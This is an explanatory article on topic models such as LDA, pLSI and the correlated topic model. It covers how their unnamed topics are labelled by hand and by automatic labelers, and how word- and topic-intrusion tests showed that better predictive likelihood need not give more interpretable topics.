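# Naming unsupervised topics: labels, word-intrusion tests and their lessons for naming learned concepts in AI

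## Topic models and the naming of topics by hand

A topic model is a statistical model that represents each document in a collection as a mixture of a fixed number of topics, which it learns from the text alone. Researchers have used topic models since the late 1990s to browse archives, track how research fields grow and shrink, and summarize collections too large for anyone to read. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities and has no name, so a person or a program has to supply one.

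*Automatic Labeling of Multinomial Topic Models* (Mei, Shen and Zhai, 2007) gives a typical example, a topic learned from abstracts of database research. Its most probable words are "views" (0.10), "view" (0.10), "materialized" (0.05), "maintenance" (0.05), "warehouse" (0.03), "tables" (0.02), "summary" (0.02) and "updates" (0.02). A human labeler called it "materialized view, data warehouse". A materialized view is the stored result of a query, which needs refreshing when the underlying tables change. That explains why "maintenance" and "updates" are on the list, but a reader who didn't know it might think the topic was property management.

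AI systems that learn their own concepts leave them unnamed, as topic models do. Training gives a neural network internal units that respond to some kinds of input, and it may give an agent internal states that represent things in its surroundings, but neither comes with a name. Naming topics is a simpler version of this problem, and researchers have studied it in experiments for two decades.

### What goes in and what comes out

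The analyst supplies the documents and a number K, the number of topics to look for. Most topic models use only the count of each word in each document and ignore word order, a simplification known as the bag-of-words assumption. Fitting the model then yields two sets of numbers. For each topic there is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, written p(word | topic). For each document there is a set of topic proportions, p(topic | document), which add up to one. Together they give the probability of meeting a word in a document:

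p(word | document) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document), summed over the K topics.

A toy example from Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, has two topics and five words. One topic gives equal probability to "money", "loan" and "bank", the other to "river", "stream" and "bank". Take a document that is three quarters the money topic and one quarter the river topic:

| Word | Money topic | River topic | This document |
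|---|---|---|---|
| money | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 1/4 |
| loan | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| bank | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/3 |
| river | 0 | 1/3 | 0 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| stream | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

"Bank" is the most likely word because both topics contribute to it. A word can belong to several topics, which is how these models handle words with more than one meaning.

In practice only the documents are known, and the program has to infer the topics from them. One common method, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. The program then goes through the words one at a time and redraws each assignment. A topic is more likely to be drawn if it already holds many copies of that word across the collection and already accounts for much of the document. Steyvers and Griffiths generated 16 small documents from the two toy topics and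 ran 64 rounds of sampling. The program recovered one topic with "money" at 0.32, "loan" at 0.29 and "bank" at 0.39, and another with "river" at 0.25, "stream" at 0.40 and "bank" at 0.35. These are close to the original probabilities of one third for each word.

The program produced two numbered lists, and people added the names "money topic" and "river topic". Even the numbers are arbitrary, since topic 5 in one run need not resemble topic 5 in the next. When Steyvers and Griffiths fitted 100 topics twice to the same 37,651 passages of educational text, they could match most of the topics across the two runs. In the worst-matched pair, one topic included the words "money, gold, poor, found, rich, silver" and the other "money, pay, bank, income, interest, tax". Someone could reasonably label both "money", but that would hide the difference between treasure and household finance.

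### LDA and two relatives

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) has been the standard topic model since 2003, when Blei, Ng and Jordan described it in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* as an imaginary procedure for writing documents. The procedure first draws a document's topic proportions at random. For each word, it then draws a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic. This assigns a probability to any document, so statisticians can search for the topics that make the real documents most probable. The topic proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, which analysts often set to favor documents that concentrate on a few topics.

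LDA was designed to fix two faults that Blei and colleagues found in an earlier model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), which Thomas Hofmann introduced in 1999. pLSI also treats a document as a mixture of topics, but it fits each training document's topic proportions separately instead of drawing them from a shared distribution. With K topics, V vocabulary words and M training documents, pLSI has KV + KM parameters, so the model grows with the collection and starts to overfit. It also has no natural way to assign a probability to a document outside the training set. LDA has K + KV parameters regardless of the number of documents, and it handles new documents as easily as those in the training set.

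LDA barely captures which topics tend to occur together, because the Dirichlet distribution makes a document's topic proportions nearly independent of one another. Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, point out that an article on genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about X-ray astronomy. Their correlated topic model (CTM) draws one number per topic from a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix represents which topics tend to occur together. It then exponentiates the numbers and divides by their sum to get proportions. The CTM is mathematically harder to fit than LDA, but it predicted unseen text better on articles that the journal *Science* published in the 1990s.

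### Held-out likelihood

Prediction of unseen text was the normal test of a topic model. The researcher sets some documents aside, fits the model to the rest, and computes how probable the model makes the ones set aside. That probability is the held-out likelihood. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, for which lower is better:

perplexity = exp( −Σ log p(document) / total number of words ),

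where the sum runs over the held-out documents. Suppose that a held-out document in the toy example consists of "bank", "loan", "money" and "bank", and that its topic proportions are the ones in the table. Its probability is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/144, and its perplexity is the fourth root of 144, about 3.5. Guessing evenly among the five words would give 5. For a real new document nobody knows the proportions, and LDA averages over the possibilities.

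Perplexity showed that pLSI handled new documents poorly. Blei and colleagues held out a tenth of 16,333 Associated Press (AP) articles and scored pLSI on each one using the topic proportions of the training articles. Perplexity rose from 7,052 with two topics to about 17 million with 100.

The field had good reasons to settle on this test. A newspaper archive has no official list of topics against which to mark a model's answers, but researchers can hide some documents from the model in any collection. The test needs no human judges, and it can compare models built on different assumptions. It also helps researchers choose K. Blei, Franks and colleagues (2006), in *Statistical modeling of biomedical corpora*, tried between 5 and 100 topics on 5,225 items from the research literature on a nematode worm. They chose 50 because using 100 improved perplexity little further. Griffiths and Steyvers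 (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, used a related quantity, the estimated likelihood of the whole collection for each number of topics. For 28,154 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, it peaked at 300 topics, though they note that the peak depends on other settings, such as which common words are removed beforehand.

Calculating perplexity doesn't require anyone to read the topics. Steyvers and Griffiths had warned that choosing too few topics makes them very broad, and that choosing too many produces odd combinations of words that nobody can interpret, but perplexity measures neither problem. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed that most papers in the field nonetheless presented their topics as meaningful or simply asserted that they were. Their experiments showed that models with better likelihood can have less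 interpretable topics.

### How researchers chose the names

The ambivalence goes back to the founding paper. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues explain that they use the word "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, but "make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their use in representing probability distributions over words. Later in the paper, they fit 100 topics to 16,000 AP articles, find that the word lists seem to capture real subjects, and mention in parentheses that they named the topics accordingly, without describing how.

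Many researchers used a topic's top words as its label. Griffiths and Steyvers identified their topics by number, listed the five or twelve most probable words of selected ones, and explained them in the text. Topic 2, for example, had to do with global climate change, and topic 280 with evolution and natural selection. This approach commits the researcher to little, which was useful for topic 109. That topic was the most characteristic of the journal's economics papers, so if they had named it after the category it seemed to mark, they would have called it "economics". But its words were ones that scientists in any field use to describe data or hedge a conclusion. Griffiths and Steyvers suspected that the link to economics was due to chance, since there were only three economics papers in the year they examined.

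Other researchers wrote a title for each topic based on its words and what they knew of the documents. In *Topics over Time*, Wang and McCallum (2006) built a variant of LDA that also uses the date of each document, and applied it to two centuries of State of the Union addresses. They printed four of the topics under the titles "Mexican War", "Panama Canal", "Cold War" and "Modern Tech", which they describe as "our own interpretation". They also ran the model on nine months of McCallum's email, and gave the title "ART Paper" to a topic that begins "xuerui, data, word, research, topic, model, andres". Hardly anyone but McCallum could have chosen that title, because it refers to a paper on the Author-Recipient-Topic model that he was writing with colleagues at the time.

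The nematode study partly automated the naming of topics. A program took the 500 most probable words of each topic, kept those that appeared in no other topic's 500, and added matching terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. This still left a long list, and Blei, Franks and colleagues themselves summed up four of the topics as sexual reproduction, chromosome structure and function, cell death, and locomotion.

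In 2007, Mei and colleagues argued that a topic's top words are often hard for non-experts to interpret. "Insulin glucose mice diabetes hormone" may be a good topic in medical science, but it means little to a general audience. Hand-written titles are easier to understand, but they take a lot of work, and nobody can write them on the fly for something like a page of search results. Mei and colleagues' most serious complaint was that such titles are subjective and drift towards the labeler's own opinions. They asserted this without measuring it, and proposed a program to choose the labels instead. *A Computational Approach to Qualitative Analysis in Large Textual Datasets* (2014) still presents naming topics by hand as the ordinary next step after fitting LDA. For example, the analyst sees "viral allograft antigen lupus" and writes "immunology".

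### Three claims in one label

Whoever puts a title on a topic makes three claims at once:

- The top words belong together.
- The label says what joins them.
- The label is true of the documents assigned to the topic.

Whether words belong together depends partly on who is reading them. When Wang and McCallum ran ordinary LDA on the same email, one topic began "cs, david, bruce, lunch, manmatha, andrew, faculty, april". McCallum presumably recognized his department in this list, where a stranger would see first names and a meal.

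A label can also miss what a coherent set of words has in common. Among the AP topics that Mei and colleagues had people label by hand, one consists of "dollar", "1", "yen", "from", "late", "gold", "down" and "london". Its label is "international stock trading", although none of the words concerns shares and most suggest currency and gold markets. Another topic, "court, judge, attorney, prison, his, trial, case, convicted", is labelled "death sentence". "Criminal trials" would fit those words, none of which refers to death. Mei and colleagues cite that topic as one that people find hard to interpret. A reader can spot both problems from the word lists and labels alone.

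Checking whether a title fits a topic's documents takes evidence beyond the topic's top words. For the State of the Union addresses, the ordinary LDA topic closest to "Panama Canal" has the top ten words "government, american, central, canal, republic, america, pacific, panama, nicaragua, isthmus". Almost anyone would title it "Panama Canal", which describes those words well. But Wang and McCallum found that the topic also covered modern trade relations with Central America and the efforts to build a railroad across Panama in the 1850s. The corresponding topic from their own model, which also uses the documents' dates, has the top words "government, united, states, islands, canal, american, cuba, made, general, war". A reader might well guess that it is about the Spanish-American War, but its occurrences cluster around the years of the canal's construction.

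This is partly because the ten words listed for the LDA topic carry about 24 percent of its probability, and those for the dated topic about 13 percent. The rest is spread over words not on the list, which also help determine which speeches the model assigns to the topic. Someone has to read the speeches to find out whether "Panama Canal" describes them.

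## Automatic labelers before large language models

An automatic labeler takes a topic's word probabilities and returns a word or phrase to stand for them. In 2007, Mei and colleagues proposed the first labeler that did more than repeat a topic's top words. They wanted labels that readers could understand and that were relevant to the topic, covered all of it, and distinguished it from the model's other topics. Their program collected candidate phrases from a body of text, then scored each phrase against each topic. Mao, Hao and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Novel Fast Framework for Topic Labeling Based on Similarity-preserved Hashing* that most later labelers use the same two steps.

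### Scoring a phrase against a topic

Mei and colleagues used phrases as topic labels because single words tend to be too general and whole sentences too specific. They extracted noun phrases with a grammatical parser and kept the 1,000 most frequent. They also used a statistical test to find pairs of adjacent words that occur together more often than chance would explain, and kept the top 1,000. On 1,848 abstracts from SIGMOD, a database research conference, the parser's most frequent phrases included "this paper" and "a set", while the top word pairs included "query processing" and "object oriented". People preferred the labels from the word pairs.

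The simpler of their two scores, zero-order relevance, considers only the words inside the phrase:

score = Σ log( p(word | topic) / p(word) ), summed over the words of the phrase,

where p(word) is the word's probability in general text. A phrase scores well if the topic makes each of its words much more probable than usual. But a phrase can mean something that its words do not mean separately. Mei and colleagues give the example of a computer science topic that contains both "tree" and "apple". If the topic makes each word 50 times as probable as usual, "apple tree" scores 2 × log 50, about 7.8, even if the documents discuss data structures and a computer manufacturer.

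First-order relevance uses the text around the phrase instead. Someone who had never heard of a "hash join" could look up passages containing the phrase and see which other words turn up there. The program does much the same when it estimates p(w | label), the probability of each word w in the contexts where the phrase occurs. It then compares this distribution with the topic's own, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, and it grows when the label's contexts rarely contain words that are probable in the topic. Since a good label has a small divergence, the score is its negative:

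score = −Σ p(w | topic) × log( p(w | topic) / p(w | label) ), summed over all words w.

Some algebra makes this easier to compute. Let p(w) be the probability of the word in the whole reference collection. Dividing both probabilities inside the logarithm by p(w) changes nothing, and it allows the sum to be split in two:

score = Σ p(w | topic) × log( p(w | label) / p(w) ) − Σ p(w | topic) × log( p(w | topic) / p(w) ).

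The label does not appear in the second sum, which is therefore the same for every candidate and cannot affect their order. The program ignores it. In the first sum, p(w | label) equals p(w, label) / p(label), so what remains is

Σ p(w | topic) × log( p(w, label) / (p(w) × p(label)) ).

The logarithm is now the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the phrase, which researchers later used to score the coherence of topics. PMI is positive when the two occur together more often than by chance and negative when they do so less often. The score is the average PMI between the phrase and the topic's words, weighted by each word's probability in the topic. It assumes that the reference collection fairly represents what the phrase means, which Mei and colleagues take for granted when the topics and the candidates come from the same documents.

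The numbers in this example are invented. The topic consists of three words, and the last two columns show how common each word is near a candidate phrase compared with the collection as a whole.

| Word | Probability in topic | Near "clustering algorithm" | Near "hash join" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clustering | 0.5 | 8 times as common | 1/4 as common |
| dimensional | 0.3 | 4 times as common | 1/2 as common |
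| algorithm | 0.2 | 2 times as common | 2 times as common |

With logarithms to base 2, "clustering algorithm" scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3, and "hash join" scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.1. The full divergences give the same ranking. If the three words make up 1, 1 and 4 percent of the collection, the divergences are 2.46 for "clustering algorithm" and 5.86 for "hash join". They differ by 3.4, as the scores do.

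Some words never occur near the phrase, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The program can leave these words out of the sum, but then they do not count against the phrase. Mei and colleagues consider it more reasonable to smooth the counts so that none is zero.

Coverage becomes a problem when a topic gets several labels, because the highest-scoring phrases may all describe the same part of it. After "clustering algorithm", the phrase "clustering technique" would add little, while "dimension reduction" might cover words that the first label missed. The program therefore picks labels one at a time, each time choosing the phrase that maximizes

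λ × score − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest label already chosen.

To keep labels distinctive, it also subtracts from a phrase's score a multiple of its average score on all the other topics. This penalizes phrases like "data management", which suits nearly every topic in a database collection.

### What people thought of the labels

Mei and colleagues asked three assessors to rank labels from different methods for 12 topics from the database abstracts and 18 from Associated Press news. The assessors saw each topic's word probabilities and most relevant documents, with the labels in random order. When three methods were compared, first place earned two points, second one and last none, so a method no better or worse than the others would average one point.

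| | Top words | Zero-order | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database abstracts, one label | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| Database abstracts, five labels | 0.36 | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| News, one label | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| News, five labels | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.48 |

First-order labels were clearly the best on the database abstracts. On news, a single first-order label was hardly better than the topic's most probable word, though first-order labels were the best when each method supplied five. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to the way scientists write, since database papers are full of informative phrases such as "mining association rules", while common phrases in the news are more like "united states" and "last year".

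The first-order score also worked better on noisy topics. When Mei and colleagues ran LDA without removing common words, they got topics that began with "the, of, a, and". For one of these, the zero-order labels included "real data" and "their data", while the first-order labels included "foreign key" and "schema matching", which are at least specific to database research.

Handwritten labels still did better than the program's. One person wrote them, and two others compared them with the first-order labels. With one label per topic, the handwritten labels scored 0.65 to the program's 0.35 on the database topics and 0.76 to 0.24 on the news topics. For a news topic with the top words "plane, air, flight, pilot, crew, force, accident, crash", the program chose "air force" and the person chose "air plane crash".

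First-order labels also depend on the reference collection. One database topic, with the words "tree, trees, spatial, r, b, disk", concerns R-trees and B-trees, structures for finding records quickly. With the database abstracts as reference text, the program suggested "r tree", "b trees" and "index structures". With abstracts from a data mining conference, it suggested "decision trees", a method of classification. Mei and colleagues present this as useful because it shows how another field would interpret the same words. But an analyst who used the wrong reference text would get a natural-sounding phrase for something the documents do not discuss.

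### Wikipedia titles and a trained ranker

A label taken from the documents has to occur in them often enough to pass a statistical test. In *Automatic Labelling of Topic Models*, Lau, Grieser and colleagues (2011) took candidate labels from Wikipedia instead, assuming that nearly every coherent topic has an article. They entered a topic's top ten words into two search engines and kept the titles of the best-matching articles. They also extracted shorter titles from the longer ones. For example, "United States Constitution" yields "United States" but not "States Constitution", which has no article. After discarding the shorter titles that had little to do with the original matches, they added the topic's top five words so that every topic would have candidates even if both searches failed.

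They then trained a program to rank the candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated about 6,000 candidate labels against their topics' top ten words. A rating of 3 meant a perfect description, 2 a reasonable label that did not completely capture the topic, 1 a related phrase that would make a poor label, and 0 an unrelated phrase. The ranker learned to predict these ratings from properties such as the candidate's length, how many of the topic's top words it contained, and how strongly it was associated with those words in Wikipedia.

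Lau and colleagues tested this on topics from 120,000 blog articles, 1,000 old books, 29,000 *New York Times* articles and 77,000 biomedical abstracts. The ranker's top labels had average ratings between 1.79, for the biomedical abstracts, and 2.02, for the newspaper. The best single measure of association, which needed no training, scored between 1.73 and 1.96. A perfect ranker would have scored between 2.29 and 2.45, so most of the possible improvement remained. A ranker trained on one collection usually did about as well on another. This is useful because someone with a new collection will not have thousands of human ratings for it.

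For comparison, Lau and colleagues reimplemented the method of Mei and colleagues and used their own ranker to reorder its top five labels. This raised the average rating of the first label from 1.26 to 1.41 on blogs, from 1.37 to 1.66 on news and from 1.53 to 1.73 on the biomedical abstracts. They could not run the older method on the books because these contained too many phrases. They also asked people to suggest any label they liked for each topic. About 60 percent of the suggestions were titles of Wikipedia articles, while only 36 percent occurred in the documents.

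Wikipedia is a limited source of labels because, as Mao and colleagues point out, it may not yet have an article on a subject that has just emerged on Twitter. They instead proposed keeping a database of topics learned from recent documents that people had already tagged, for instance with hashtags. A new topic then gets the labels of the most similar topics in the database.

### Embeddings, summaries, images and generated labels

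By the mid-2010s, labelers could use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Kou, Li and Baldwin (2015), in *Automatic Labelling of Topic Models using Word Vectors and Letter Trigram Vectors*, used embeddings to compare topics with phrases from the topics' documents. On news topics, six annotators rated the resulting labels 1.94 out of 3 on average, against 1.60 for a version of the first-order score and 1.04 for the topic's top word. Kou and colleagues also tried a method that compares only the three-letter sequences in the topic's words and the phrase, without using their meaning. Its labels averaged 1.86 on news and 2.13 on abstracts from a machine learning conference, where they scored highest. This suggests that raters are fairly satisfied with a grammatical phrase made from the topic's own words.

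Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *Automatic Labelling of Topics with Neural Embeddings*, applied embeddings to Wikipedia titles, which removed the need for search engines. They gave each title two embeddings, one learned from the text of its article and one from the places where the title appears in other articles. For a topic beginning "blogs, vmware, server, virtual", the first kind favored specific titles such as "microsoft exchange server", and the second favored general ones such as "software" and "operating system". The program added the two similarity scores together and passed the best candidates to a trained ranker. Bhatia and colleagues used the same topics as Lau and colleagues and the same scale from 0 to 3, with each ranker trained on ratings from the collection on which they tested it:

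| Collection | First label, Lau and colleagues | First label, Bhatia and colleagues | Best candidate, Lau and colleagues | Best candidate, Bhatia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Books | 1.91 | 1.99 | 2.29 | 2.49 |
| News | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 1.79 | 1.99 | 2.31 | 2.51 |

The biomedical topics gained the most, while the news topics gained nothing. The two sets of ratings came from different groups of raters five years apart, so small differences between them mean little. Bhatia and colleagues made a better comparison by applying both sets of ranking features to the same candidates. Their own features scored higher on all four collections, by 0.08 to 0.15. The average label was still only reasonable on the raters' scale.

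In *Automatic Labeling of Topic Models Using Text Summaries*, Wan and Wang (2016) argued that any phrase is too short to explain a topic. Their labels are summaries of up to 250 words, made of sentences from the documents. The program chooses sentences that are typical of the topic and cover many of its words, and avoids sentences with words from other topics. Three judges ranked these summaries against ten top words and against three phrases chosen by the method of Mei and colleagues. On news topics, the summaries scored 1.83 out of 2 for relevance, the phrases 1.00 and the words 0.67. On database topics, the scores were 1.80, 1.40 and 0.87. The judges also said that the summaries took more than five times as long to read, so Wan and Wang suggested showing the phrase first and the summary only to readers who ask for it.

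An image is quicker to understand than any of these labels, and it works in every language. Aletras and Stevenson (2013), in *Representing Topics Using Images*, searched Wikipedia for images with a topic's top five words and chose one from the first 20 results. Their program favors images that resemble the other results and whose titles and file names fit the topic. On 300 topics, the program's choices had an average rating of 2.00 out of 3, compared with 2.24 for images picked by people and 1.79 for images picked at random from the results. The search itself therefore accounted for most of the rating, and the program closed a little under half of the gap between random and human choices.

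Ratings like these measure whether people like a label, not whether it helps them. Aletras, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Topic Representations for Exploring Document Collections*, noted that nobody had tested whether labels help, and compared word lists, phrases and images in a document search task. According to Wan and Wang, people found the phrases easier to interpret than the word lists or images. Bhatia and colleagues cite a related timed experiment in which people again found phrases easier to interpret than word lists, but judged the relevance of documents equally well with both.

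All of these programs select something that already exists. Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels*, instead trained a neural network to write a label one word at a time, as large language models would later do. No collection of labelled topics was large enough to train it, so they made one from 300,000 Wikipedia articles, treating 30 words from each article as a topic and the title as its label. They used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the network's labels with ones that people had rated highly. The best version scored 0.929, slightly better than the 0.902 for printing the topic's top two words. They did not ask anyone to rate the new labels directly.

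The examples are less impressive than the score. For a topic beginning "vote, house, election, poll", one version generated "united states house of representatives elections in illinois", although none of the topic's top ten words points to Illinois. A program that picks from existing titles can also choose one that is too specific, but a program that generates labels can add details of its own.

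### A label for every topic

None of these labelers has a rule for leaving a topic unnamed. They always return the highest-scoring candidate, and Lau and colleagues added the topic's top five words to the candidates so that there would always be one. A meaningless topic therefore still gets a label, and because most labelers draw on titles or common phrases, that label usually reads as well as any other.

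A high score does not rule this out. Suppose half of a topic's probability lies on words about earthquakes and half on words about baseball. A phrase that has a PMI of 5 with the earthquake words and 0 with the baseball words has a first-order score of 2.5, which is higher than the 2.3 of "clustering algorithm" in the example above, where the topic had a single theme.

Wan and Wang describe a news topic whose top words include "fire, miles, area, north, southern, people, coast, homes". They give "southern california" as the sort of phrase a labeler would extract. Their summary of the topic includes sentences about thunderstorms from North Carolina to Texas, an earthquake felt around San Francisco, and a fire near Los Angeles. Only the fire was in southern California. Readers can easily see from the summary that the topic mixes different events, but they can't see this from the phrase. The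 method of Mei and colleagues gave the same three phrases, "data analysis", "data integration" and "data set", to two different topics, one of which was about privacy.

Several researchers removed bad topics before labeling the rest. Lau and colleagues learned 400 topics and kept 228, dropping those whose top words had a low average PMI with one another or included few nouns. They found that the discarded topics were mostly "hard-to-label junk topics or mixed topics". They dropped 15 of the 100 biomedical topics, but 62 of the 100 from books. Bhatia and colleagues reused those 228 topics, and Aletras and Stevenson also filtered out incoherent topics. Kou and colleagues removed what they call bland topics, whose probability is spread too evenly over many words. For Twitter, they also dropped topics that matched no news topic, and the two rules together removed 30 of 40 topics.

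This was sensible for comparing labelers, but it means the ratings above come from the topics that were easiest to name. An analyst who runs the same programs on every topic in a model should expect worse labels, and won't be able to tell from the labels alone which topics caused them.

The filters also let some bad topics through. Alokaili and colleagues tested their network on topics from the same 228, including "mr, mrs, young, lady, look, friend, tell, mother, miss, father", which they judged to have no obvious theme. The network labelled it "the". Empty labels like this don't reliably identify bad topics, because the network also wrote "and" for "artery, vascular, coronary, stent, vein, vessel", which a doctor could name. Alokaili and colleagues attribute this second failure to the training data, since Wikipedia is a general source and the topic is specialized.

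## The word-intrusion and topic-intrusion tests of 2009

A labeler that names every topic does not show which topics were worth naming. Asking people what a topic means only partly solves this, because people looking for a meaning in a list of words can usually find one. In 2009, Chang and colleagues instead gave people puzzles with a known answer. They added an intruder, either a word to a topic's most probable words or a topic to those a model had assigned to a document, and measured how well people could spot it.

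### Word intrusion

A word-intrusion item consists of six words in random order. Five of them are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is a word that is improbable in this topic and probable in at least one other. Chang and colleagues give this example:

dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow

Most people quickly pick "apple", because the other five are animals. But the words in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" have nothing in common, so people can only guess.

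The intruder has to be improbable in the topic because it might otherwise belong there. If the program added "sheep" to a list of animals, people could reasonably fail to pick it out. The intruder also has to be probable in another topic, because most words in a vocabulary are rare and people might pick a rare word just for being unusual. A word that is prominent in another topic looks about as ordinary as the other five.

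Chance alone will sometimes lead people to the intruder, so several people answer each item. The topic's score is its model precision:

model precision = number of people who chose the intruder / number of people who answered

If seven out of eight people choose "apple", model precision is 0.875. Someone who guesses at random has a one in six chance of choosing it, so topics whose words have nothing in common should score about 0.17 on average.

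Scores can also fall well below that. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven out of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the model's own words for the topic. At most one person can have found the planted word, so the topic scored no more than 0.125. Yet four of its five words are about lawmaking, and an analyst could name it much more easily than a list of five unrelated words, which would probably score higher. A low score can therefore mean that a topic has no theme, or that it has a clear theme and one stray word. The individual answers help to tell these cases apart, because people tend to choose different words when there is no theme and the same word when only one doesn't fit.

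High scores can mislead as well. Morstatter and Liu (2018), in *In Search of Coherence and Consensus*, used the word-intrusion test on LDA topics from Yahoo News and from abstracts of European research projects. Everyone who saw the news topic "series, fans, season, show, episode" found the planted word, "leveon". When Morstatter and Liu asked people to pick two words that did not belong, their second choice was "fans". The original test had missed this weaker misfit because the planted word was so obvious. Morstatter and Liu also tested lists of words drawn at random. One of these, "maps, resource, visual, manifestation, seem", scored far better than the others because many people thought "can" looked out of place, and it happened to be the planted word.

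Morstatter and Liu's remedy was to measure how widely people's second choices spread over the topic's own words. In a good topic, no word stands out as the next worst, so the choices should scatter. But they also scatter in a meaningless list, and many of the random lists scored well, so Morstatter and Liu recommend using the measure together with model precision.

### Topic intrusion

A topic model also estimates how much of each topic a document contains, and topic intrusion tests whether people agree with those estimates. A worker sees the title and opening of an article, along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three have the largest proportions in the article, according to the model. The program picks the fourth at random from topics with a low proportion in the article, and the worker must identify the topic that does not belong.

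To save time, the test shows the worker only the first 500 characters of the article. Chang and colleagues thought this was enough because newspaper and encyclopedia articles tend to begin with an overview. They also pointed out that people who use topics to search for documents usually see little more than a title and an abstract.

The share of correct answers would treat all mistakes alike. But a document's third-largest topic may have only a slightly larger proportion than the planted one, and someone who confuses the two hardly disagrees with the model. Chang and colleagues therefore used a score called topic log odds:

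topic log odds = Σ [ ln(proportion of the planted topic) − ln(proportion of the chosen topic) ] / number of people,

where the sum runs over everyone who answered. A correct answer adds zero. If the planted topic has a proportion of 0.05, choosing a topic with 0.15 adds ln(0.05/0.15), or −1.1, and choosing one with 0.5 adds −2.3. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose that the planted topic has a proportion of 0.01, and that six out of eight people choose it. The other two choose a topic with a proportion of 0.20. The score is then

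2 × ln(0.01/0.20) / 8 = 2 × (−3.00) / 8 ≈ −0.75.

This number depends on how extreme the model's proportions are, as well as on what people choose. If the planted topic had a proportion of 0.001, the same eight answers would score −1.32. Two models can therefore get different scores even when people make the same choices.

An LDA model with 50 topics scored well on the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which is almost entirely about a dance. It scored very poorly on "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. Chang and colleagues were not surprised that people's judgments differed from the model's topic assignments on an article with so many themes. The workers were also at a disadvantage because they had read only the article's opening, while the model had used the whole text.

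### Better predictions, worse topics

The experiment compared LDA with its predecessor, pLSI, and its successor, the correlated topic model (CTM). Chang and colleagues fitted each with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which gave them 18 models. They removed proper nouns from the texts because people in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to find the intruders. In their conference talk, they reported testing 50 topics and 100 documents from each model.

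The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who needed no special training. They earned between 7 and 15 cents for a job of ten items, and eight people did each job. After answering, they could look up the "correct" answer, which was presented as another user's response. This feature was meant to make the work more engaging, and small trials suggested that it did not bias the answers.

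Chang and colleagues also held out a fifth of the documents to measure how well each model predicted unseen text. The first number in the table is the average log likelihood per word, for which higher (closer to zero) is better. The second is the predictive rank, for which lower is better. It is the average position of a held-out document's words in the whole vocabulary, sorted from most to least probable under the model for that document.

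| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 / 784 | −7.334 / 789 | −7.338 / 796 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 / 778 | −7.265 / 762 | −7.283 / 785 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 / 777 | −7.247 / 756 | −7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 / 962 | −7.533 / 937 | −7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 / 936 | −7.439 / 880 | −7.475 / 952 |
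| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 / 930 | −7.387 / 852 | −7.436 / 945 |

The CTM generally predicted best, with the best rank in five of the six rows but the best likelihood in only three. The margins were small. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, where its lead over LDA in likelihood was largest, the CTM gave each held-out word about 4 percent more probability than LDA did.

The CTM did worst in the tests with people. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and both LDA and pLSI generally did better than the CTM on topic intrusion. pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew, which Chang and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. The CTM's topics still had meaning for people, since its average precision was well above chance.

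Higher likelihood also tended to go with lower precision when Chang and colleagues compared models of the same type. In topic intrusion, the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, while the CTM's got worse as its likelihood improved. They concluded that likelihood is negatively correlated with the quality of topics. The data are weak support for this conclusion, because the separate trend line for each type of model on each collection has only three points. But the results do show that a model can become better at prediction without its topics becoming more meaningful to people. This undermined the usual practice of choosing a model, or the number of topics, by its likelihood and then presenting the topics as themes.

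### Why prediction and meaning can diverge

A model gains likelihood from any regularity that helps it predict words, whether or not readers would recognize it as a subject. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found an LDA topic in the *New York Times* with the top words "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks". Only 23 percent of people found the intruder. The top words are stock words from the newspaper's real estate listings. A model that has learned them can predict the next listing well, but someone who does not have listings in mind will see little connection between "bath", "taxes" and "weeks".

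A model with more topics can give many small regularities their own topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that precision fell as likelihood rose because topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. If a model splits one subject into three lists of words that tend to occur in slightly different articles, its predictions may improve even though no reader could say how the lists differ.

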